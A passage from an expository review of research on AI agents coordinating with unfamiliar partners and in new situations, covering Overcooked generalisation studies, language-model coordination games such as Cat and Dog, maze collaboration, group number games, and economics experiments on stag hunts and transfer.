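The specialist had an advantage in its own kitchen, so Jha and colleagues tried to give the cross-environment agent the same advantage. They made five copies of a trained agent and trained each copy for another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen, equal to about 3% of the original training.

The extra practice substantially raised the copies' scores with new partners in the kitchens where they had practised. But in the 100 newly generated kitchens, their average fell to 41.7, below that of the agent before the extra practice. The partner had been a copy of the agent throughout, so the obvious cause of the drop is the narrower range of kitchens. The copies still did better than agents trained in a single kitchen from the beginning, which scored zero. But a small amount of specialised practice removed some of the generality that 3 billion steps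 had produced, and systems that keep learning from a narrow range of everyday use could lose generality in the same way. Jha and colleagues did not try mixing generated kitchens into the extra practice, which might have limited the loss.

### How new were the new kitchens?

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, object that Jha and colleagues trained their agent on variations of the test kitchens. The objection is fair, because all five wall plans appeared repeatedly in training and the 100 new kitchens used them too. Only the exact arrangements used in the tests were missing from training.

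In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' own test, the generator has no access to the standard kitchens. It places up to 15 walls and one or two of each object on an empty grid. The table shows four ways of choosing the training kitchens and how often the resulting agents solved the five standard ones. A pair solves a kitchen by delivering at least two soups. The figures are for agents playing with copies of themselves, using the best of three network designs.

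| Source of the training kitchens | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Random generation | 3.8% |
| Random generation, repeating kitchens the agent can still learn from (PLR) | 3.7% |
| Small edits to earlier kitchens (ACCEL) | 0.04% |
| A second learning program that designs kitchens (PAIRED) | 14.7% |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 99.7% |

PAIRED rewards the designer for kitchens that one learning agent handles much better than another, which tends to produce kitchens that are difficult but possible. It was the only approach with any real success, but it still failed in about 85% of games. The network could learn the task, because it solved nearly every game when it trained directly on the test kitchens.

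Ruhdorfer and colleagues then paired the agents with unfamiliar partners of varying skill. These partners had trained in the test kitchen by themselves or as part of a varied population. The next table gives the share of games that the PAIRED agent solved with a copy of itself and with partners from a fictitious co-play pool. The last column gives the results when an agent that acts at random takes its place.

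| Kitchen | PAIRED agent and its copy | PAIRED agent and new partner | Random agent and new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 40.4% | 60.2% | 8.5% |
| Coordination Ring | 18.0% | 35.2% | 30.9% |
| Cramped Room | 9.0% | 77.7% | 69.4% |
| Counter Circuit | 0.0% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Forced Coordination | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The PAIRED agent did better with strangers than with a copy of itself in four of the five kitchens. The strangers knew the kitchen and could often do the cooking alone, so even teams with a random agent succeeded in 69% of games in Cramped Room. The PAIRED agent clearly improved on random actions only in Asymmetric Advantages. In Forced Coordination, where the stranger couldn't finish a soup without help, the team almost always failed.

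Varied situations may still teach coordination despite these results, because the training was poor in other ways. About a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to solve, and many were too simple to require close cooperation. The agents also trained for only about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for Jha and colleagues' agent.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the agents from Jha and colleagues and tested them in 32 other kitchens, most made by mirroring, rotating or squeezing simple layouts. The agents averaged 0.46 points per game, or about one soup every 43 games, since a soup is worth 20 points. The PAIRED agent averaged 19.9, or about one soup per game. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and differences in how they set up the retrained agents could have affected the result. If the result holds up, cross-environment training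 taught the agents to cope with rearranged objects in five familiar floor plans, but not with new floor plans, even simple ones.

### When both the partner and the situation are new

A crisis may bring an unfamiliar partner and an unfamiliar situation at once, so varying both in training would make sense. Jha and colleagues tried this by combining generated kitchens with E3T, so that the partner acted at random half the time. In the standard kitchens, the combination scored 28.2, far below the 130.5 of the agent trained on varied kitchens alone. In the 100 new kitchens, it scored 58.1, above the specialised copies' 41.7. During training, it earned only about half the reward of the ordinary cross-environment agent. Jha and colleagues attribute the poor results to the added noise and suggest that the combination needs a larger network and more training.

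In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had more success with Cross-Environment Co-Play, a two-stage training method.

1. Train several partners separately by cross-environment self-play, and save early, middle and late versions of each. Every partner can then cook in many kitchens, but the partners differ in habits and skill.
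2. Freeze the partners and train a new agent, drawing both a partner and a kitchen at random for each game.

If *P* is the pool of partners, the second stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim M,\;j\sim P}\,[S(i,j,e)].$$

This resembles fictitious co-play, except that the situation varies as well. It also replaces the random actions in Jha and colleagues' attempt with partners that behave consistently, so the agent can learn to recognise their behaviour.

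While learning to act, the agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, *z*. From *z* and its own action *a*, the agent predicts the next state *s′*. The training objective subtracts a penalty for poor predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(i,j,e)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s'\mid z,a)],$$

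where λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the partner is standing by a pot with an onion, the agent can only predict the next state correctly by judging whether the partner is about to drop it in. Accurate prediction therefore requires *z* to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, cross-play scores fell clearly.

One experiment separated the effects of new partners and new situations using a foraging game in which two agents on a grid must meet at one of two goals and stay there. It held back some goal positions and some partners for testing, which gives four combinations of familiar or new partners with familiar or new goal positions.

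| | Familiar goal positions | New goal positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar partner** | All methods did well | Self-play and fictitious co-play failed; cross-environment training coped |
| **New partner** | Cross-environment training lost ground | Cross-environment training scored about half as much as the combined method |

This result is less favourable to environment diversity than the one in Dual Destination. The agents may have learned rules that still work when the goals move, such as "go to the goal further left". If an agent from another training run learned "go to the goal further right", the two would disagree wherever the goals were. Moving the goals during training does not lead either agent to abandon its rule, because each trains with a copy of itself that follows the same rule. The problem appears only when an agent is paired with a partner that follows a different rule.

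Zhang and colleagues found evidence of such conventions in Overcooked too. They placed separately trained cross-environment agents in identical positions and recorded what each one did. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the agents differed from one another about as much as agents from a fictitious co-play pool (0.299 against 0.309 on a measure that is zero when all agents behave alike). The low collision rate fits Jha and colleagues' suggestion that varied tasks encourage general norms, but some arbitrary habits evidently survive.

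The combined method also seems to have taught the agent to judge its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues could tell from *z* whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and their accuracy improved as the game went on. They could not do this with the internal state of an agent trained by cross-environment self-play. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, and one pot already contains two onions while a nearer one contains one. It tends to use the nearer pot and leave the last onion to its partner if the partner is skilled, but prefers to walk to the fuller pot and complete that soup itself if the partner is poorly trained. This is an example of the general skill described at the start, which is relying on a partner only when the partner is likely to do its part. The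 agent's inference is fairly crude, though, because *z* captures broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions.

The combined agent had never trained in the standard kitchens, but its average cross-play score there was higher than that of every other method tested, including several that had trained in them. It also did better than cross-environment training alone in 100 newly generated kitchens. Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people, assigned each to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and had them play one game with each of six agents. The combined agent scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens. Participants also rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating.

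The comparison with specialists is unsettled because the human study left out E3T, the specialist that had outscored the cross-environment agent in Jha and colleagues' study. The combined method also needed about seven times as much training as a single cross-environment agent, with 3 billion steps for each of the six partners and the final agent. Some of its advantage could come from that extra computation, although the foraging results suggest that meeting different partners had a separate effect. Ruhdorfer and colleagues' objection about familiar walls also applies to Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked results, which relied on Jha and colleagues' generator.

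### What the generated situations have in common

Zhang and colleagues define their tasks as games that have the same possible states, actions, rules, rewards and length, and differ only in how they start. Jha and colleagues also keep the rules and rewards fixed. A "new situation" in their experiments is therefore one where the pots, onions, goals or agents start in different places. Ruhdorfer and colleagues vary the walls more freely, but their cooks still make the same soup for the same 20 points. Their paper uses the example of a robot in a disaster-response team to explain why agents need to cope with new partners and new environments together, but the test has nothing like the stakes or urgency of a disaster.

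These experiments cover two of the five changes that a crisis may bring: a new partner and, in a limited sense, a new situation. None of them tests an agent with rewards, deadlines or numbers of participants that it did not encounter in training.

Generators could vary those things too, at a price. Kang and colleagues point out that cross-environment training requires the developer to be able to modify the environment, and they gave it 3 billion steps in their comparison, against 30 million for their own method and most of the others. Changing the rewards would also demand a different kind of learning from changing the layout. Suppose that a wrong guess in Cat and Dog costs *L* points instead of 10. Using the light is then better than removing the wall only if the chance that Bob reads it correctly exceeds

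$$\frac{5+L}{10+L}.$$

At the usual penalty of 10, Alice should choose the light only if she is at least 75% sure of Bob. At a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to about 95%, so if she is 90% sure, she should switch from the light to the wall. If Alice had practised in a million rooms, with the light in a different place each time but the penalty always at 10, she would have had no reason to learn to switch when the penalty rises.

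## Language models that meet unknown partners

The agents in the kitchen experiments learned by trial and error, so they acquired only what their training games rewarded. A language model can act in a new situation from a written description, without training on the task. For example, it can respond to a penalty of 100 that it has never practised with, because it can read the figure in its instructions. It also draws on a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people cooperate and what they take for granted. Language models might therefore coordinate better than other agents in situations that nobody trained them for.

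Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent built on language models. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the history of the game, then chooses its next action. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program for both players, which then plays without further input from the model. The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently made partners and should aim for a high score with them.

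### Nine small games

Each of the nine games isolates a particular difficulty.

- Cat and Dog, described earlier, asks whether an agent will choose the safe fallback when no convention exists.
- Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats the same problem for ten rounds, with coloured levers in place of the animals and shapes in place of the light, so the players have time to build a code. A harder version scrambles the link between the button Alice presses and the shape Bob sees.
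- In Tiny Hanabi, one player's action can reveal a hidden card to the other. The original game has a single best convention, worth 10 points. A modified version, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, has two equally good conventions and a safe option worth 8.
- In Narrow Tunnel, two agents must swap ends through a gap that only fits one. It imitates a filmed stand-off between two Waymo driverless cars, each trying to give way to the other.
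- In Brittle Bridge, both agents must cross a bridge that collapses if they stay on it together for more than one turn. A collapse costs 1,000 points.
- In the Matrix Game and Permuted Levers, both players must pick the same option from several that look alike. Permuted Levers gives them ten attempts with five levers.

### Opposite "natural" conventions

In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues paired text agents built on different companies' models and ran ten games for each pairing. The agents scored well below the 5 points they could have secured by removing the wall.

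In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini reasoned that signalling was risky because neither meaning of the light was inherently better. It considered the wall, which guaranteed 5 points, but judged a potential 10 "much better". It then chose "light on means cat", on the grounds that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 saw that the light was on and decided that the natural convention was "light on means dog", because switching on a light is an active warning. It never considered bailing, and the pair lost 10 points.

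Gemini's reasoning described the signal as ambiguous, but its choice didn't reflect this. Nothing in that reasoning supported the 75% confidence needed to justify using the light.

Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times to see what it tends to do. When playing Alice, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Mistral's Ministral-14B switched on the light whichever animal they saw, so even a Bob who knew their habits could only guess the animal. GPT-5.2 did better, removing the wall about 75% of the time.

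The researchers then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model that consistently treats one convention as natural should benefit, because its copy would treat the same one as natural. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise switched on the light for both animals.

Rewording the game also changed the models' choices, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When Alice had to choose between a red and a blue light instead of between on and off, GPT models removed the wall more often and two smaller models removed it less often. Translating the rules into German changed the results again. This is worrying for crises, since an agent that is cautious under one description of a problem may be reckless under another.

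### Larger models and longer reasoning

Two of the smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, came close to ideal play. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they bailed when they saw a signal. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is many times larger than Qwen3-14B, did much worse.

When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, its average score fell from 3.2 to 0.9, because it more often reasoned as if it and its partner shared a convention. With more reasoning, three newer models instead became more cautious, though to very different degrees. The table shows how often each one removed the wall as Alice.

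| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Even with high effort, Claude Opus 5 used the ambiguous light in about a quarter of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while Google's newer model removed it more often than its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro had preferred the light, but in a later set of games Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 every time it played Alice, which means it always removed the wall.

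That later set paired Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 with one another. The twelve pairings of different models averaged about 2.9 points. This figure is imprecise because each pairing played only five games, but it gives no sign that newer models have solved the problem.

### Failures beyond Cat and Dog

To limit costs, Hayler and colleagues tested text agents on all nine games only with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 still failed at rates of 4% to 53% in seven of the nine. The researchers considered even the lowest of these rates high because the games are so simple.

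The two exceptions were Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. In Permuted Levers, Grok averaged 6.1 matches in ten rounds and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.2. Both scores are close to the 6.4 that two players would average if they pulled levers at random until they matched, then repeated their choice.

Code agents, which are programs written by language models, played with unfamiliar partners in all nine games. The table gives average scores for programs from five models. Each program first plays both roles, then plays with another program written by the same model, and finally with programs written by different models.

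| Game | With itself | Same model, another program | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |

In Cat and Dog, pairs of programs written by different models did slightly worse than if Bob had guessed at random. When the same model wrote both programs, Gemini 3 Pro's were always compatible, but those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5. The Brittle Bridge scores are harder to interpret because some programs collapsed the bridge even when they controlled both players.

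Many of the programs relied on an ordering, such as matching the first animal in the alphabet with the first state of the light, but they often used different orders. Some put "on" first, while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which reversed the code. An alphabetical rule would also reverse in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### Where human knowledge helps

The same habit of ordering produced one of the code agents' best results. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs from different models independently matched the labels in alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.5 points. Traditional zero-shot methods ignore the labels, so they choose the safe option, which is worth 8 points. But in the original Tiny Hanabi, the best convention conflicts with that order. Some programs followed the order and others followed the payoffs, and the average score for programs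 from different models fell to 6.5.

Text agents had their clearest success in Hint-Guess, a card game in which both players hold cards with two features, such as a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of her own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. The hinter can show 3C to indicate 2B, although the cards share no feature, because the guesser can infer that she would have shown 1A if the target were 1A.

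People average 0.75 out of 1 in this game, and text agents matched them. Hayler and colleagues paired four models with one another in four types of puzzle. In the three simpler types, which included puzzles like the example above, every model gave the hint a person would give. In the hardest type, the models gave that hint 94% of the time, and the guesser found the target 92% of the time. However, text agents occasionally failed in ways that would be unlikely between people, and code agents did poorly because they fell back on sorting the cards.

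Language models also solved a game that standard reinforcement learning often fails to solve. Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. She can jump before he decides whether to pull it. A sensible Alice would jump only if she knew there was a trampoline, so Bob can infer from her jump that the lever is safe to pull. Two widely used learning methods usually produce an Alice who never jumps and a Bob who never pulls, since neither can gain by changing alone. Programs written by several language models found the better solution, probably because a model can reason about both players' moves at once.

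These successes depend on both players drawing the same inference. In a smaller version of Hanabi, text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that a reinforcement learning method achieved. In one common failure, the player receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", which says that the receiver will eventually play every hinted card, but the player giving the hint didn't. Knowing human conventions can therefore cause a failure if one agent assumes a convention the other isn't using.

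### Rules that every agent shares

Hayler and colleagues propose addressing these failures with coordination-friendly definitions, short sets of general rules that independent developers agree to give their agents. Under the handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It checks for this by considering whether a different but equivalent signalling convention would work just as well, and whether two similar players could swap roles.

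With these rules, text agents removed the wall in Cat and Dog and scored 5 in every pairing. Code agents from different models improved from −0.5 to 4.5 there, but the rules rarely helped them in other games. The next table shows how often text agents failed when playing with a copy of themselves, before and after they received the rules.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
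| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |

The improvement in Ad-Hoc Conventions is misleading. A game counts as a failure there if the pair scores 49.5 or less, just under the 50 points it would earn by revealing the answer in all ten rounds. The rules led both models to reveal the answer every round, which eliminated failures but lowered Grok's average from 95.8 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 82.7 to 50.

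Players who have never met could do much better than 50. Suppose Alice signals in the first round and Bob guesses what she means. If he is right, they keep the code and finish with 100 points. If he is wrong, they lose 10 points, but he now knows what the signal means, so they win the other nine rounds and finish with 80. The average is 90. The rules led the agents to give up about 40 points because they treated a convention that the players could establish during the game as one they could not. Off-belief learning has the same weakness.

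Hayler and colleagues regard excessive caution as the lesser evil, and high stakes strengthen their case. If a wrong guess cost *L* points instead of 10, learning the code would earn

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(90 - L) = 95 - \tfrac{L}{2}$$

on average. This beats the assured 50 only while *L* is below 90.

Caution caused a different problem in Brittle Bridge, where Grok failed twice as often with the rules because each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge. But its average score improved from −150 to −16. Even one collapse in the 50 games would have lowered that average by about 20 points, so the rules had replaced collapses with stand-offs. This is a large improvement if waiting does little harm, but not if both agents urgently need to cross.

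The rules are also more useful to Alice than to Bob. If Alice follows them, she can remove the wall herself. Bob can't make her do that, so if she signals instead, the best he can do is bail for 0.5. He depends on her developer having adopted the rules too.

Hayler and colleagues also searched for better rules automatically, by having a language model propose edits and keeping the versions that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. Under the resulting rules, agents should prefer actions that make sense for several interpretations a partner might have. The search used only programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast, but the rules also improved Grok's play as a text agent, and did so more than the handwritten rules. They produced modest gains when programs written by different models played together.

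Another experiment tested whether models could learn from examples instead of rules. Before playing Cat and Dog, the models read examples of ideal play in three other games, including one with a similar safe option. The twelve pairings of different models averaged about 4.8 points, compared with 2.9 without help and 5 with the handwritten rules. Some pairs still lost games by misreading the light. The samples are too small to establish that the examples helped, but stating the principle worked better than leaving the models to work it out.

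### When the agents can talk

Alice and Bob can't discuss what the light means, but many real agents can exchange messages. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversation is enough for agents to coordinate. They gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but could communicate however they liked for up to 50 turns.

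If the shortest route has *a* steps and the pair finishes *b* steps from the goal, the pair scores (*a* − *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75. The researchers tested each of 32 models alone with the full maze, alone with both partial copies, and paired with a copy of itself. The second test is a useful comparison because the model has to combine the same information as a pair, but without a partner. Nearly all the models did significantly worse when collaborating.

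In one failed conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as row and column, while the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the agents didn't notice the mistake immediately. One sentence stating the order of the coordinates would have prevented the confusion.

Which model spoke first made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. o3 usually opened by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing information, but when it replied to GPT-4.1 mini, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style.

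Davidson and colleagues found that a single opening message from o3 could substantially improve the performance of two weaker agents. o3 had seen only half the maze when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given them the solution. It helped less the longer the weaker agents had talked before it joined. This suggests that developers should have agents agree on terms at the start of an encounter, though a deadline may leave no time for it.

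Pairs of copies also had about 40% lower odds of a conflict than pairs of different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may communicate more carefully. Still, the results show that skill at solving a problem alone is a poor guide to skill at solving it with a partner.

Part of the difficulty is knowing what to communicate. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compared agents that name their preferred action with agents that also say how likely each action is to be right. In a simplified example, Alice's first clue makes her 70% confident in option A. Bob combines this with his own clue and lowers the figure to 55%. Alice can infer Bob's clue from the new number, and adding her remaining clue lowers the chance to 45%, which makes B the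 better choice. If they had only named options, Bob would have said "A" whatever his clue was, so Alice would have learned nothing from him. Naming only actions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time in this example.

The probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. In the maze task, Shi and colleagues found that language models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than naming an action. Correcting the probabilities using past results consistently improved the agents' decisions.

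This correction may not carry over to a crisis. Calibration is measured as an average over a set of cases, so a correction fitted to routine cases could be badly wrong in new ones. For example, an agent that was overconfident in routine cases but underconfident in an emergency would need the opposite adjustment in the emergency.

### Learning from earlier games

Language models can also keep a record of past encounters and use it in later ones. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares how much groups of people and groups of models learned from repeated play. In the game, each player privately chooses a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn either whether the total was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was. They can't talk,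 and they have 15 rounds to find the target.

The researchers recreated 18 ten-game sessions from an earlier study of people, with the same targets and group sizes (2 to 17 players). Human groups improved from one game to the next, needing about 0.9 fewer rounds per game when told only the direction of the error and 0.6 fewer when told its exact size. Most model groups barely improved, even though they could see the results of every earlier round and game. One of them, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, got steadily worse when told the exact size of the error.

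Models also used the exact error less well than humans did. Human groups of two or three took 9.3 rounds on average when told only the direction of the error, but 4.3 when told its size. Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning step by step, took 8.1 rounds with the direction only and 9.0 with the size. Every model tested beat the human average in small groups with directional feedback. In groups of ten or more, however, Gemini with step-by-step reasoning never solved a game with exact feedback.

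Knowing the size of the error creates another coordination problem, because some players have to hold back. If three players learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, they overshoot by 60. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error, while model groups corrected 139%, so the model groups tended to overshoot.

Overshooting by that much shouldn't keep a group from reaching the target, because each error would still be only about 39% as large as the last. The models' constant switching probably made coordination harder. Human players changed their numbers less often as the group approached the target. In the largest groups, 19% of them kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, while no model ever kept its number for a whole game. When some players keep their numbers, fewer are left to coordinate.

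Combining different models made their behaviour more varied but didn't improve results. With exact feedback, small mixed groups took 13.8 rounds on average, more than any small group using a single model. Prompting the agents to adopt steady roles didn't reliably help either.

Maini and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. They could raise the chance of staying from almost 0 to almost 100%, and groups with intermediate chances often did best. A group in which everyone stays can't correct an error, so the useful skill is knowing when to stay, not a general tendency to stay. The researchers limit their conclusions to this kind of game, and the models they compared with people date from 2024 and 2025.

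The Concordia contest tested whether agents could handle new social situations, including ones where the parties' interests partly conflicted (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). Twenty-five teams submitted agents that all used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B. The teams could change only the code around the model, such as the parts that stored memories or planned replies.

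The contest had five types of text-based situation. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers considered a strike, contestants on a reality show played strategic games, and two villages threatened by raiders negotiated an alliance. Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers tested them on 14 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar characters. In some scenarios the tested agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the other characters, and in some, copies of it formed the majority.

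The average score was 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" baseline agent. The need to persuade, negotiate, coordinate or follow a convention lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points in each case. Smith and colleagues note that these failures may partly reflect the limits of the model, which was small even by 2024 standards.

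Several teams reported that their agents did much better in the public scenarios than in the hidden ones, which suggests the teams had tailored their code to the public examples. Yet the hidden scenarios were variations on the same five situations, with different times, places, characters and numbers of players.

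## When the payoffs or the number of parties change

Crises often raise the penalty for failure or bring in more parties, and either change can make a dependable convention too risky to use. In Cat and Dog, using the light is better than removing the wall only if Bob's chance of reading it correctly is above the threshold given earlier, (5 + *L*)/(10 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong guess.

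Suppose Alice starts with no idea how reliable Bob is, and the light has worked in all *n* of their games so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that it will work next time. This exceeds the threshold when *n* is greater than *L*/5, so the number of successful games she needs grows in proportion to the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong guess | Bob must be right more than | Unbroken successes needed |
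|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% of the time | 3 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 201 |

After ten successes in a row, Alice should use the light at the usual penalty but remove the wall if the penalty rises to 100, even though Bob is as reliable as before. The estimate also assumes that he reads the light in a crisis as he did in the routine games. If the crisis might change his behaviour, ten successes are even weaker evidence that he will read the light correctly.

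Higher stakes raise the threshold only if failure becomes worse relative to success. If a crisis multiplies every reward and penalty by ten, the threshold stays at 75%, because the possible gain and loss grow by the same factor. The threshold can fall if the safe option becomes worse. For example, if Alice could not remove the wall and her only alternative to signalling was to bail for 1 point, signalling at the usual penalty would be worthwhile whenever Bob was right more than 55% of the time.

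### A five-dollar bet about larger groups

Economists have tested how people respond to such changes by having them play one game and then another. They call the outcome a group settled on in the first game a precedent, and study whether it guides play in the second. Many of these experiments begin with a stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters. Together they can catch a stag, and each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes for the stag without the other gets nothing.

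In *Coordination and Transfer*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) describe a $5 bet they made in the late 1990s. Van Huyck had found that groups who played a long series of varied stag hunts in pairs tended to settle on the stag, if they settled on anything. Cooper asked whether such a group would do equally well in an eight-person minimum game, where each player picks a number and everyone's reward depends on the lowest number in the group. Van Huyck thought it would, and Cooper disagreed.

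They tested two groups of eight. Both learned to cooperate in the stag hunts, and both quickly fell back to the safe choice in the minimum game. Cooper had won, but the two agreed that the test had been too harsh to settle the underlying question. If each person cooperates with probability 0.8, a player in a stag hunt has an 80% chance of meeting a cooperator. In the minimum game, all seven others have to cooperate, and the chance of that is

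$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21.$$

The two kinds of change make each other worse. Suppose that Alice had to signal to seven Bobs with her light, and that a single wrong guess incurred the penalty for the whole group. For signalling to beat the wall, each Bob would have to be right about 96% of the time at a penalty of 10, and more than 99.3% of the time at a penalty of 100. A convention that works 95% of the time is more than good enough for one partner at the usual penalty, but it falls short of both thresholds.

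These calculations assume that the players make mistakes independently. Seven copies of one language model might all read the light the same way, in which case their number would not make coordination harder. But a single misreading would then affect all seven.

### A principle that carried over

Cooper and Van Huyck designed a more forgiving test. Twelve groups of eight students first played 75 stag hunts, with a different partner from the group each time. The safe option paid *y* points whatever the partner did, while the joint option paid 370 if both chose it and nothing otherwise. The joint option therefore paid more on average only if the chance that the partner would choose it was above *y*/370. The experimenters redrew *y* between 1 and 369 for every game, so this threshold ranged from almost 0 to almost 1. They also added a small random bonus to every payoff to make the games look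 less alike, and kept switching the positions of the two options on the screen so that nobody could succeed by repeating an action from the last game.

By the last fifteen games, eight of the twelve groups had settled on the joint option, choosing it at least 80% of the time, and none had settled on the safe one. In four groups, every player chose the joint option every time.

The students then played 14 games of a quite different kind with the same group. All eight players chose a number from 1 to 7. Before each game, they learned whose choice they had to match: the lowest of the other seven, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. If *x* is a player's number and *m* is the number to match, the payoff was

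$$120 + 20m - 10(x-m)^2.$$

Each player earned 260 if all chose 7 and 140 if all chose 1. A player who chose 7 when the number to match was 1 lost 220.

This design varies how many failures a group can tolerate. If each of the seven others chooses 7 with probability 0.8, their lowest choice is 7 only 21% of the time. Their second-lowest choice is 7 58% of the time, because one person can choose a lower number without changing it, and their third-lowest is 7 85% of the time. Making a joint plan robust to one or two failures can therefore help more than making each party somewhat more reliable.

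Students who had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers than 14 groups without that experience. Nearly all of the difference came from the games in which few failures were tolerable, because the inexperienced groups already chose high numbers in the others. The more often a group had chosen the joint option in the stag hunts, the higher its later numbers were. A student's first choice in the stag hunts did not predict later numbers, which suggests that the students had learned to aim for the best joint outcome and were not simply trusting from the start. The evidence linking stag hunt choices to later numbers is fairly weak because it comes from only twelve groups. Those groups' average choices were still well below 7.

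This is some of the best evidence that coordination learned in one kind of situation can carry over to another, because the two games shared neither actions nor payoffs. But the successful groups had in effect learned to ignore the threshold. They chose the joint option even when it made sense only if they were nearly certain their partner would choose it too, and this paid off because everyone in the group had learned the same thing. The same habit could lower their payoffs with an outsider who hadn't learned it. Cooper and Van Huyck themselves question whether the lesson would have carried over if the groups had changed.

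The experimenters also mistakenly multiplied all the stag hunt payoffs by ten for two of the groups, and saw no obvious effect on play. This is expected, because scaling every payoff equally does not change the threshold. The result therefore gives little reassurance about a crisis in which only the losses grow.

### Variety that taught the wrong lesson

Another comparison in the same experiment gives less support to the idea that varied practice builds general skill. Some groups played 42 rounds of one version of the number game, in which they always had to match, for example, the third-lowest choice. Their average choice rose from 4.27 in the first seven rounds to 5.16 in the last seven. Among groups whose version changed at random from round to round, the average fell from 4.22 to 4.12.

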